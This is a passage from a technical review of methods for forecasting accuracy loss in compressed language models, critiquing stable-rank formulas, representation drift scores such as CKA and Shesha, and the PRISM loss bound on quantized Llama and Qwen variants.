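For vanilla SVD, the best formula on five of the six tasks combined the logarithms of stable rank and model size and left out the compression ratio. A developer can use such a formula to identify fragile models but not to choose a compression ratio, because it gives the same forecast for a model whether the developer keeps 90% of the parameters or 10%.

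### The truncation bound

Xu's theoretical case for stable rank starts from a bound on the error of truncation. Keeping the $k$ strongest directions of $W$ preserves $\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2$ of the summed squares. None of these terms exceeds $\sigma_1^2$, so together they come to at most $k\sigma_1^2$. Dividing by the total, which equals $\rho_s\sigma_1^2$ by the definition of stable rank, gives a minimum for the share that truncation discards:

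$$\frac{\|W-W_k\|_F^2}{\|W\|_F^2}\;\geq\;1-\frac{k}{\rho_s(W)}.$$

Here $W_k$ is the truncated matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. No rank-$k$ approximation has a smaller squared error than $W_k$.

In the earlier example, with singular values (4, 2, 1, 1), the bound is exact at $k = 1$ but already uninformative at $k = 2$. The stable rank is 1.375, so at $k = 1$ the bound is 1 − 1/1.375, or 27%, which equals the share discarded, 6/22. The bound is exact at $k = 1$ for any matrix, because the only term kept is $\sigma_1^2$ itself. At $k = 2$ the bound is −45%, which gives no information because an error can't be negative. Truncation at $k = 2$ discards 9%.

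The bound has the same problem at realistic sizes. A 4096 × 4096 matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about 1024. Keeping 1024 directions halves the number of parameters, and the bound is then zero, although truncation discards about 38% of the sum of squared singular values. Training usually makes the spectrum steeper, which lowers the stable rank. The bound is therefore of little use for square matrices unless the developer removes more than half of the parameters.

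Xu extends the argument to effective rank, which appears in ASVD's best pooled formula, but the bound does not hold for effective rank. In the example the effective rank is 3.36, so at $k = 1$ the bound puts the loss at 70% or more, but the true loss is 27%.

A developer who has computed all the singular values doesn't need a bound, because they give the exact truncation error. Stable rank takes less computation, since it requires only the largest singular value and the sum of the squared weights. Neither quantity measures whether the lost directions mattered to the model's answers.

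### Attention and feedforward layers

Xu also offers a reason why forecasts should work better for attention. Attention multiplies a matrix of values $V$, computed from the text, by an output matrix $W_O$. If compression adds errors $\Delta_V$ and $\Delta_O$, the product changes by

$$(V+\Delta_V)(W_O+\Delta_O)-VW_O = V\Delta_O+\Delta_V W_O+\Delta_V\Delta_O.$$

The size of each term is at most the product of the sizes of its factors, so we can calculate an upper limit on the total from the size of the errors and how strongly $V$ and $W_O$ stretch their inputs.

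A gated feedforward layer multiplies two sets of activations entry by entry, the gate $G$ and the up projection's output $U$. Errors in the two change each product by $G\Delta_U+U\Delta_G+\Delta_G\Delta_U$, so the effect of an error depends on which neuron it falls in. Suppose two neurons have gate values of 2 and 0. An error of 1 in $U$ changes the first neuron's product by 2 and doesn't change the second's. A spectrum contains no information about which neurons a given text will activate.

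The contrast is weaker than it looks because attention errors also depend on the text. The term $V\Delta_O$ vanishes if the values have no component along the damaged directions. Xu acknowledges this dependence, notes that the analysis leaves out attention's softmax, and presents the explanation as a hypothesis. The results don't consistently support it. Feedforward damage was easier to predict than attention damage under SVD-LLM, and also under vanilla SVD when each of the six tasks was taken separately.

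Xu tested the idea further by truncating random matrices with the same dimensions as Qwen3's. As the share of parameters kept fell from 87% to 10%, the relative error rose from 0.07 to 0.94 in attention output and from 0.34 to nearly 1 in feedforward output. The feedforward error was larger at every ratio tested, and it grew by a smaller factor only because it started higher, yet Xu concludes that attention is more sensitive and that feedforward layers tolerate harder compression.

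### The sign of the formula

The recommended formula has a more basic problem, which is that its explanation reverses the meaning of $\gamma$. Xu defines $\gamma$ as the number of parameters after compression divided by the number before, so a high $\gamma$ means mild compression. The explanation treats $\gamma$ as "compression aggressiveness" and stable rank as resistance to compression, so a larger product of the two should mean more damage.

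If two models have mean stable ranks of 20 and 40, keeping half of each model's parameters gives products of 10 and 20. Keeping 90% of the first model's parameters raises its product to 18. If the coefficient $b$ is positive, the second model has the larger predicted loss, as the truncation bound would suggest, but keeping more of the first model's parameters also increases its predicted loss, which makes no sense. If $b$ is negative, keeping more parameters helps, but the second model, which has the flatter spectrum, appears easier to compress, which contradicts Xu's explanation. A product such as $(1-\gamma)\bar\rho_s$ would avoid the conflict.

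Xu does not report the fitted coefficients, and a high correlation could arise with either sign of $b$. A negative $b$ seems more likely, since keeping more parameters almost always helps. In that case, stable rank may be a proxy for something else, such as model size. Larger models often tolerate compression better, as Liu and colleagues found for 3-bit weights.

The derivation doesn't resolve this. Xu adds up the truncation bound over all matrices and gets an expression of the form $1-\gamma/\bar\rho_s$, which moves in the right direction with both quantities. Xu then treats this quotient as equivalent to the product $\gamma\bar\rho_s$, a step Xu describes as heuristic.

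The statistics are also fragile, because each ASVD correlation for a single part of the model rests on only 16 results. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.890 on 16 independent results has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.96. That interval assumes Xu chose the formula in advance, but 0.890 is the best result from many formulas. The best of 42 unrelated predictors would typically reach about 0.6 on 16 results by luck, before any cross-validation. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain 0.890, but it could account for much of the weaker figures. It is also unclear where the recommended formula came from. In the results, Xu attributes it to the genetic search, but it is not among the 42 templates or the 20 discovered formulas that the paper lists.

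Xu acknowledges not having fitted the formula on one model family and tested it on the other, or compared it with a linear fit to $\gamma$ alone. The comparison matters more to a developer, who already knows how many parameters each planned variant will keep. Computing stable rank is worthwhile only if it improves on the prediction from $\gamma$ alone.

### Beyond short answers and low-rank methods

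In all six of Xu's accuracy tasks, the model chooses between given answers. Even with an accurate forecast of these scores, a developer could therefore approve a variant that can't write out a solution.

Xu leaves quantization and pruning to future work, and the truncation argument doesn't apply to them. Rotating a weight matrix leaves its singular values unchanged but can spread one outlier across many entries, so two matrices with the same singular values can have very different rounding errors. Pruning methods such as Wanda choose individual weights to remove, and singular values don't determine where those weights are.

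Developers can also forecast damage by deliberately damaging the original model. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, added noise, zeroed weights, and removed neurons or layers at random in eight models, and recorded how quickly each of 16 short-answer tasks failed. These failure rates correlated at 0.807 with the rates under two pruning methods and GPTQ quantization. This approach takes far more computation than calculating a spectrum, because the damaged models have to be run on the tasks, but it covers the methods that Xu leaves out. To predict how much accuracy would remain, Wang and Bagci also had to test each compressed model on four calibration tasks, and the typical error was still 11 to 12 percentage points. The order of failure did not carry over reliably to long answers, and multi-step reasoning became more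 fragile under pruning.

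## Comparing the compressed model's internals with the original's

Once a variant exists, the developer can compare its hidden states with the original's without an answer key or generated text. The developer runs both models on the same prompts and takes one vector per prompt from each, usually the hidden state at the last token or the average over all tokens. For $n$ prompts and hidden states of length $d$, this gives an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ for the original and another, $Y$, for the variant. The developer subtracts the mean from each column, so that a constant shift doesn't affect the result, and then computes a single similarity score from the two matrices. Drift is usually defined as one minus this score.

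### Three ways to score drift

The obvious approach is to compare the two models' hidden-state vectors entry by entry for each prompt. The best-known similarity scores instead stay the same when either model's hidden states are rotated, because researchers designed them for separately trained networks, in which the same feature can appear in different neurons.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. For each model, one calculates the dot product between every pair of prompts' vectors. The result is an $n \times n$ table, in which a large entry means that the model represents two prompts similarly. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector, and it simplifies to

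$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale both matrices so that the squared entries of each sum to 1. The squared distance is then

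$$d^2=\min_R\|Y-XR\|_F^2=2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values.

Shesha, the score that Raju proposes, depends only on rank order. For each model, one lists the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of prompts. If $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two lists and $\rho_s$ is Spearman correlation, then

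$$\text{drift}=1-\rho_s(D_X,D_Y).$$

Raju also uses the name Shesha for a measurement of a single model, which splits the hidden dimensions into two random halves and correlates the distances from one half with those from the other. The two measurements are separate functions in Raju's software, according to its *Drift Metrics* documentation, and the drift results below use the formula above. Raju attributes Shesha's sensitivity partly to its changing when the hidden states rotate, which CKA does not. This is true of the split-half version but can't explain the drift results, because rotating every vector leaves the cosine distances between prompts unchanged.

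Suppose the prompts are a true and a false statement about arithmetic and a true and a false statement about geography. The original model represents them as (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), so the first coordinate encodes the subject and the second encodes whether the statement is true. Compression sets the second coordinate to zero. The compressed model still separates arithmetic from geography, but the true and false statements about each subject now have identical vectors, so no later layer can distinguish them.

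The diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ are 64 and 4, and those of both $X^\top Y$ and $Y^\top Y$ are 64 and 0. CKA is therefore $64^2/(64\sqrt{64^2+4^2})$, or 0.998. The squared Procrustes distance is $2-2\sqrt{64/68}$, or 0.060. For Shesha, compression reduces the number of different distances among the six pairs of statements from three to two, which lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.866. The table also shows two other changes.

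| Change to the hidden states | CKA drift | Squared Procrustes distance | Shesha drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate goes from ±1 to 0 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.134 |
| Second coordinate goes from ±0.01 to 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.134 |
| The two coordinates swap places | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

CKA barely changes in the first case because it weights each direction by the square of its variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows. The subject has 16 times the variance of the truth value here, so it counts 256 times as much. Shesha, by contrast, can overstate small changes because it uses only the ranks of distances. It gives the same score when the lost coordinate is a hundred times smaller. In a real model, many distances are nearly equal, so tiny changes can reorder them.

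In the last row, the truth value is stored where later layers read the subject, so the variant would fail even though all three scores are perfect. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) notes more generally that a score which ignores rotations can stay at 1 while performance varies greatly. Rounding errors are unlikely to rotate every vector in the same way. Still, quantized variants normally keep the original's coordinates, so ignoring rotations has little benefit for them. Ignoring rotations is more useful for distilled students with shorter hidden states. CKA and Shesha work on these students without modification, because they compare tables whose size depends only on the number of prompts.

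### Earlier criticism of CKA

Ding and colleagues argued that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. To test this on BERT, Google's 2018 text model, they deleted principal components from the last layer's hidden states, starting with those of lowest variance. At each stage they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to determine from the remaining components whether a film review was positive. As a baseline for drift, they used the distance between BERT models trained from different random starting points.

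CKA drift exceeded its baseline only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes exceeded its baseline earlier, at about 85% of components deleted, but this was still late because accuracy had already fallen to 70%.

Ding and colleagues compared 140 sets of hidden states that differed in random seed and number of deleted components, and found a Spearman correlation between drift and lost accuracy of 0.75 for CKA and 0.86 for Procrustes. CKA was slightly better than Procrustes at predicting differences between layers (0.905 against 0.890 on the film reviews). On models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, drift correlated moderately with differences in accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of sentence (0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes). Neither score worked well when the pretraining seed also varied.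 The correlations for accuracy on a stress test involving numbers were 0.12 for CKA and 0.07 for Procrustes. Those models had not been compressed, but the task resembles the developer's in that the models were similar overall and differed in a specific ability.

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, started with two identical sets of vectors and moved a single data point in one of them. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, this brought CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate. The cause is again the squaring, which lets the large dot products of a point far from the rest dominate that set's table. Davari and colleagues concluded that CKA is easy to manipulate without substantially changing a model's behaviour.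 *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proved that CKA can tend to zero even between two networks that compute the same function, if one contains enough duplicates of some features.

Using too few prompts can also inflate ordinary CKA. The score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when the hidden states have far more dimensions than there are prompts (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). A developer who runs 50 prompts through a model with 4096-dimensional hidden states would have this problem. A debiased version of CKA, which Raju uses, corrects it.

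For small changes, there is a simple limit on how far CKA can move. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if the centred table of dot products changes by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its overall size, then

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\leq 2\varepsilon^2.$$

A 10% change in the table therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.02. *AttnDiff* relies on this stability to recognize models that share an origin. The same stability is a drawback for a developer looking for damage, as it was with the spectral signatures of weight matrices.

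### The Geometric Canary experiments

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, April 2026) compares the three scores under three kinds of damage to the models: random noise in the weights, quantization to 8 and 4 bits, and LoRA adapters. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that adds a small low-rank matrix to a weight matrix. Raju filled the adapters with random numbers instead of training them, so they were effectively another kind of noise.

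In the noise experiment on 26 sentence-embedding models, Raju embedded 800 film-review sentences at every noise level and used a simple classifier to label them positive or negative. The Spearman correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. On 15 generative models of up to 7 billion parameters, with all three kinds of damage, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903, respectively.

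The table shows averages over the 26 embedding models. (Raju's text describes the film-review task, but the caption of the original table names a different one, STS-B.)

| Noise level | Accuracy loss (points) | Shesha drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 31.5% |
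| 0.30 | 9.4 | 48.8% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| 0.50 | 22.5 | 81.3% | 77.2% | 71.6% |

The high correlations are weaker evidence for drift scores than they seem, because adding noise both increases drift and lowers accuracy. Almost anything that grows with noise would correlate with the accuracy loss, and in these averages the noise level itself ranks the losses perfectly. As with stable rank, a drift score is only worth computing if it adds information beyond each variant's settings, which the developer already knows.

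The accuracy test was also forgiving. Raju fitted the classifier to the damaged embeddings at each noise level, so it could adapt to any change that left the two classes separable. The later layers of a quantized language model are not refitted in this way. Classifying a sentence also takes only one step, so the experiment provides no evidence about long solutions.

Shesha crossed a 5% drift threshold at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of the 26 models and tied with it in the other seven. Its average lead was little more than one noise step. Raju did not compare the scores with a short set of questions, so these results don't show whether Shesha gives earlier warning than a behavioural test. The first version of this work, Raju's *Geometric Stability* (2026), reports that Procrustes crossed the same threshold first in all 26 models.

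Raju nevertheless recommends Shesha over Procrustes because Procrustes raises more false alarms. In stable cases, where accuracy fell by less than 1%, Procrustes raised an alarm 44% of the time, compared with 7.3% for Shesha and CKA. A figure caption in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha, based on 124 observations from the LoRA tests. The text doesn't specify the data behind the 44% and 7.3%, but *Geometric Stability* presents the false-alarm analysis as part of the experiment on 15 generative models, which also included noise and quantization.

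Much of the gap probably comes from how Raju scaled the scores. Between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.10, Procrustes drift doubles, while CKA and Shesha drift both more than quadruple. We would expect this if the Procrustes figure is a plain distance and the other two behave like squared distances. Numbers below 1 shrink when squared, so Procrustes crosses a 5% threshold after a much smaller change. If the average Procrustes figures were squared, they would cross it at a noise level of about 0.15 instead of 0.04, which is later than CKA does on the same averages. Procrustes would then be the slowest of the scores to signal a change instead of the quickest, although its ranking of the models would stay the same.

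AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on ranking, and the three measures had almost identical AUROCs on the LoRA tests: 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, Shesha detected 90.2% of the damaged cases and Procrustes 85.4%. Those percentages match 37 and 35 out of 41, so the difference may be only two cases.

The results are most limited for quantization, the only one of the three that developers use to compress models. Raju's text gives an average Shesha drift of 3.6% for 4-bit models, but a table in the appendix gives 6.2%, along with 4.2% for CKA and 9.7% for Procrustes. For 8-bit models, the text gives 0.74% and the table 2.1%. The 5% threshold falls between the two 4-bit figures, so if the table is right, the average 4-bit model would set off Shesha's alarm, even though Raju found that quantization did little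 harm to accuracy. Because hardly any quantized models failed, the experiment also can't establish how many failures a drift score would miss.

### Scores built for compressed models

Two workshop papers from one research group report even higher correlations by combining several measurements into one score. Shinde and Sharma (2026), in *Do Coresets, Pruning, and Quantization Preserve Neural Network Representations?*, propose REPS, which has four components:

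- the effective rank of the representations
- how many neurons still activate
- how well the representations separate the classes
- how closely the decay of the eigenvalues matches the original's

REPS had a Pearson correlation of 0.988 with lost accuracy, compared with 0.141 for the similarity of the weights. (Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

Shinde and Sharma tested REPS on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Class separation, one component of the score, measures accuracy almost directly on such a task, because a classifier works by separating the classes. A worked solution to a maths problem has no equivalent set of classes, so it isn't clear what would replace this component in a language model. Shinde and Sharma also examined how sensitive the score is to each component's weight. A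 developer applying REPS to a new kind of model would have to choose those weights again.

The group's other score, ASAND, applies to reasoning in language models, but it compares weights instead of hidden states. In *When Pruning Breaks Reasoning*, Sharma and Shinde compute it from the alignment between the original and pruned weights, the sparsity (the share of weights set to zero), a decay term that adapts to the sparsity, and the change in the distribution of weights. They pruned Qwen-0.5B by various amounts and tested it on GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. ASAND's Pearson correlations were 0.948 and 0.972, higher than those of CKA, cosine similarity and ordinary distances between the weights.

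Removing up to 5% of the model's weights made its reasoning more consistent, but removing more than 30% made it collapse. Sharma and Shinde attribute the improvement to the removal of small weights that were interfering with the rest. Any score that treats all drift from the original weights as damage would wrongly count this light pruning as harmful.

The 30% limit is specific to this very small model. The 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama kept its full AIME score at 30% sparsity. The correlations also need caution, because a score can reach a high Pearson correlation just by separating working variants from collapsed ones. ASAND's formula also includes sparsity, so the natural baseline is a curve fitted to sparsity alone, which could capture both the early improvement and the collapse.

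### Drift without harm

Every score in this section treats distance from the original as a sign of damage. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, provide the clearest evidence that hidden states can change recognizably without much effect on what a model writes. They used GPTQ to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They gave every version the same questions, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, and trained a linear probe to identify whether each state came from the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version.

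The probe did no better than guessing (33.3%) at the embedding layer, which GPTQ had not changed. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% immediately after the first quantized layer, stayed there through the middle layers, and remained above 80% in the final third. Scaling every hidden state to the same length made no difference, so the information was in the direction of the hidden states. Their length alone gave an accuracy of about 60% at best.

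Izawa and colleagues then looked for the same information in the answers. They had the unquantized model read each version's answers, averaged its hidden states over each answer, and trained another probe on the averages. This probe's accuracy was just under 40%. In the Gemma model's best layer, it correctly identified 4-bit text 47.6% of the time but could hardly distinguish 8-bit text from 16-bit.

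Liu and colleagues found 8-bit quantization lossless for every reasoning model they tested. If that also holds for the 8-bit variants here, the first probe was separating models of equal ability with almost no errors. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it detected quantization would reject all the 8-bit variants.

The experiment shows that the effect of 4-bit quantization was much harder to detect in the text than in the hidden states, but it doesn't establish that the quantization was harmless. The 4-bit model's text did differ, since models fine-tuned on examples picked out its answer more than 85% of the time when they saw all three side by side. The text probe also measured traces of quantization, not whether the answers were correct, and one wrong digit in a calculation would barely affect an average over hundreds of tokens.

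Raju found a more extreme example when comparing 23 pairs of related models, nearly all of them a base model and the version trained to follow instructions. Shesha drift exceeded 10% in every pair and reached 33% for Llama-3.2-3B, more than five times the higher of the two figures for 4-bit quantization. Instruction tuning generally makes a model more useful, but by this measure it looks far more damaging than rounding the weights to 4 bits.

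One possible way around this is to train a detector on examples instead of using a fixed formula, but the results of Izawa and colleagues suggest that such a detector would not transfer easily. They trained a single LoRA adapter that, within about 600 training steps, enabled models to report their own bit width from their internal states. It failed on quantization methods absent from its training data, and even on GPTQ with a different group size (the number of weights that share one scale). A damage detector trained on one quantizer's variants could likewise work only for that quantizer.

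## From changed features to a bound on the loss

CKA, Procrustes distance and Shesha measure how far hidden states have moved, but take no account of how the model turns those states into a choice of token. PRISM, the method of Lin and Sun, adds this step. It compares the hidden states that enter the output head in the original and in the variant, and calculates an upper limit on the loss gap between the two models. It needs one teacher-forced pass of each model over the same reference text. That pass also gives the loss gap itself, so what PRISM mainly adds is a breakdown of the damage into three parts: scale, shape and head. (It also ranks variants more reliably than the measured gap does when only a few reference texts are available.)

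### Deriving the bound

The derivation works because the output head is linear. For a given token, let $z$ be the final hidden state, and let $h_j$ be the column of the head that belongs to vocabulary token $j$. The logit of token $j$ is the dot product $z\cdot h_j$. If the correct next token is $y$, the loss is

$$\ell=-z\cdot h_y+\log\sum_j e^{z\cdot h_j}.$$

A variant can differ from the original in its hidden states, its head or both. To separate the two, Lin and Sun imagine a hybrid model that passes the variant's hidden states through the original's head. If $L_O$, $L_V$ and $L_{\text{hyb}}$ are the average losses of the original, the variant and the hybrid, the triangle inequality gives

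$$|L_O-L_V|\;\leq\;|L_O-L_{\text{hyb}}|+|L_{\text{hyb}}-L_V|.$$

The hybrid applies the original's head to the variant's hidden states, so it differs from the original only in its hidden states and from the variant only in its head.

To limit the first difference, we need to know how fast the loss can change as $z$ moves. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_z\ell=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(h_j-h_y),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. The probabilities of the wrong tokens add up to at most 1, so the gradient can't be longer than $K$, the largest distance between any two token vectors in the head. Moving $z$ by a distance $r$ therefore changes the loss by at most $Kr$. A limit of this kind is a Lipschitz constant. $K$ is 2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.46 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The usual constant, $\sqrt2$ times the head's largest singular value, is 51 times as large for Llama and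 64 times as large for Qwen.

The next step is to measure how far apart the two models' hidden states are. Let $Z_O$ and $Z_V$ hold the hidden states for the same $n$ tokens, one per row. The average distance between matching rows is at most the root-mean-square (RMS) distance, whose square splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1n\|Z_O-Z_V\|_F^2=\underbrace{(\rho_O-\rho_V)^2}_{\text{scale}}+\underbrace{2\rho_O\rho_V(1-\Omega)}_{\text{shape}}.$$

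Here $\rho$ is the RMS length of a model's hidden states, and $\Omega$ is the cosine similarity between the two matrices when we treat each as one long vector. The equation is a rearranged law of cosines, where scale is the difference in length and shape is the difference in direction.

The difference between the heads works similarly. Replacing one head with the other changes the logits by $z(H_O-H_V)$, and the loss can change at most $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the logits. The head term is therefore $\sqrt2$ times the RMS length of the change in the logit vector. Adding the two limits gives the full bound,

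$$|L_O-L_V|\;\leq\;K\sqrt{(\rho_O-\rho_V)^2+2\rho_O\rho_V(1-\Omega)}\;+\;\sqrt2\,\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}(H_O-H_V)\big\|_F,$$

where $\Sigma=Z_V^\top Z_V/n$. Weighting by $\Sigma$ means that errors in the head count only in directions that the variant's hidden states actually use.

The theorem also allows a rotation of the variant's hidden states before the comparison, as in Procrustes, but the head term must then include the same rotation. This fixes a weakness of the drift scores. In the earlier four-statement example, CKA, Procrustes and Shesha all gave zero drift when a variant's two coordinates swapped places. In that example, $\Omega$ falls from 1 to 0 without a rotation. Adding one makes the hidden states match again, but the mismatch then appears in the head term. Lin and Sun normally leave out the rotation because quantization keeps the original model's coordinates.

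### The bound for Llama-3.1-8B

Q2_K is the most heavily compressed GGUF variant that Lin and Sun tested. On MMLU, the hidden states have an RMS length of 138.95 in the original Llama-3.1-8B and 143.86 in its Q2_K variant. The similarity between the two sets is 0.7751. The scale part is (143.86 − 138.95)², or about 24. The shape part is 2 × 138.95 × 143.86 × (1 − 0.7751), or about 9,000. The square root of their sum is about 95, and multiplying by 2.61 gives a feature term of about 248. Adding the head term of 19.6 gives a full bound of 267.7, compared with a measured loss gap of 0.366.

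The table lists this variant and nine others in order of their bounds. Labels starting with Q are GGUF formats. INT8 is the 8-bit format of BitsAndBytes, and FP4 and NF4 are its 4-bit formats.

| Variant | Similarity Ω | Feature term | Head term | Full bound | Measured loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.9989 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| INT8 | 0.9881 | 56.2 | 0 | 56.2 | 0.0265 |
| Q6_K | 0.9946 | 37.9 | 18.8 | 56.7 | 0.0049 |
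| Q5_K_M | 0.9913 | 48.3 | 18.8 | 67.0 | 0.0045 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.9765 | 79.2 | 18.9 | 98.1 | 0.0356 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.9299 | 136.7 | 0 | 136.7 | 0.1422 |
| Q3_K_M | 0.9414 | 125.0 | 18.8 | 143.8 | 0.0808 |
| FP4 | 0.9197 | 145.1 | 0 | 145.1 | 0.1306 |
| NF4 | 0.9125 | 155.4 | 0 | 155.4 | 0.0750 |
| Q2_K | 0.7751 | 248.2 | 19.6 | 267.7 | 0.3658 |

The bound is useless as a guarantee. A model that gave all 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of only 11.8, and every bound in the table is higher than that. The bound is more than 700 times the measured gap for Q2_K and around 100,000 times the gap for Q8_0.

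### Why the bound is so loose

Much of the excess comes from the constant $K$. The bound assumes that the model puts all its probability on a wrong token, that this token's vector is as far as possible from the correct one's, and that the hidden state moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In practice, the model predicts many tokens correctly with high confidence. If it gives the correct token a probability of 95%, the wrong tokens share the other 5%, so the gradient's norm is at most $K/20$.

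The bound also does not allow for cancellation between tokens. Compression raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, and these changes partly offset each other in the average, but the bound adds up their absolute sizes. If the first-order changes cancel almost completely, the increase in average loss scales with the square of the error, so it shrinks much faster than the bound as the error gets smaller.

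*Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) gives a similar result for errors in the weights, called the linearity theorem. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), the first-order term vanishes because training has brought the model to an optimum. For small errors, the increase in perplexity is then a weighted sum of the layers' squared relative errors. The MMLU results fit this pattern. Between Q4_K_M and Q2_K, the feature term grows by a factor of 3.1 and the loss gap by a factor of 10, close to 3.1 squared. The fit is much worse on some other benchmarks, including ARC.

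The head term is also loose because it adds up changes over the whole vocabulary. A head term of 19.6 corresponds to a typical change of only 0.04 in each logit. Raising every logit by 0.04 would produce a head term of about that size without changing any probability.

These problems don't necessarily change the ranking of variants. $K$ and $\rho_O$ are the same for every variant of a given model on a given benchmark, so neither overestimating every gap by the same factor nor squaring changes the order. The ranking can be wrong when two variants have errors of similar size in directions that matter to different degrees. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Lin and Sun rely on experiments to establish how good the ranking is.

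Also, a large bound doesn't imply a large loss gap, even though a small bound would guarantee a small one. If a developer doubled every final hidden state and halved the weights in the head, the logits would stay the same, but the feature term would be 2.61 × 138.95, or 363, well above the one for Q2_K. The problem isn't limited to rescaling. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can have nearly the same output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and still have representations that no linear map brings close together.

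For the same reason, a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. On MMLU, the Q2_K variant of Qwen3-8B-Base has a similarity of 0.98, which would be typical of a good 4-bit variant of Llama. But its loss gap is 0.45, larger than that of Llama's Q2_K variant, which has a similarity of 0.78.

### How well the bound ranks variants

Lin and Sun ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, with 512 examples from each of five benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, TriviaQA (short factual questions) and SQuAD (questions about a given passage). They scored only the tokens of the reference answer, which is usually one token on the multiple-choice benchmarks and a whole worked solution on GSM8K.

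Over the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the Spearman correlation between the bound and the loss gap averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.53 (Qwen on ARC) to 1.00 (Qwen on SQuAD). Connecting drift to loss did not improve the ranking over ordinary drift scores. CKA averaged 0.899 on the same hidden states and Procrustes distance 0.898. SVCCA, which finds the directions in the two models' hidden states that correlate most strongly, also averaged 0.899. The version of PRISM that includes a rotation reached 0.906. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Lin and Sun found no reliable difference between any of these scores.

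The head term made the ranking slightly worse. Similarity alone averaged 0.890, adding the scale part changed this to 0.888, and adding the head term lowered it to 0.875. Only the GGUF variants have a head term, which pushes them down the ranking whether or not the rounded head does any harm. On Qwen's ARC results, the bound ranked the variants with an unrounded head almost perfectly, and the correlation fell to 0.53 only when Lin and Sun pooled them with the GGUF variants.

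The average of 0.875 also doesn't show where the errors fall. In the MMLU table, the bound correctly puts Q8_0 first and Q2_K last, but a developer could have predicted that from the labels. The order is often wrong among the 3-bit and 4-bit variants, where the choice is harder. NF4 has a higher bound than FP4, but its loss gap is little more than half of FP4's. Q3_K_M also has a higher bound than the GPTQ variant but a smaller loss gap. Leaving out the head term would correct the second error but not the first, because neither NF4 nor FP4 rounds the head.

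For these five variants alone (Q4_K_M, Q3_K_M, GPTQ, FP4 and NF4), the Spearman correlation on MMLU is 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the full set of Llama variants. On the other four benchmarks, the correlations for the five variants are between 0.40 and 0.70. The average over all five benchmarks is 0.48, compared with 0.92 for the full set. Five variants are too few for a precise estimate, but the bound separates light from heavy compression far better than it separates one moderate option from another.

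Lin and Sun repeated the tests on five more 8-billion-parameter models, including three tuned to follow instructions and one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The average correlation over all seven models was about 0.79. GSM8K, the only benchmark with long solutions, had the lowest average, 0.73. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B the correlation on GSM8K was −0.02. Lin and Sun attribute this to noise, because that model's average loss gap was only 0.0036. The set contained no 2-bit or 3-bit variants of this model, so it also lacked the badly damaged cases that make a ranking easy.

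The reasoning model had a different problem on SQuAD, where the correlation was 0.52. Its Q2_K variant had a loss gap of 0.014, far below the 0.132 of Q4_K_M, although Q2_K's hidden states had moved much further. This is possibly because improvements on some answers offset declines on others. Lin and Sun's target is the absolute gap, so an improvement in average loss counts the same as an equal increase.

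### What scale, shape and head diagnose

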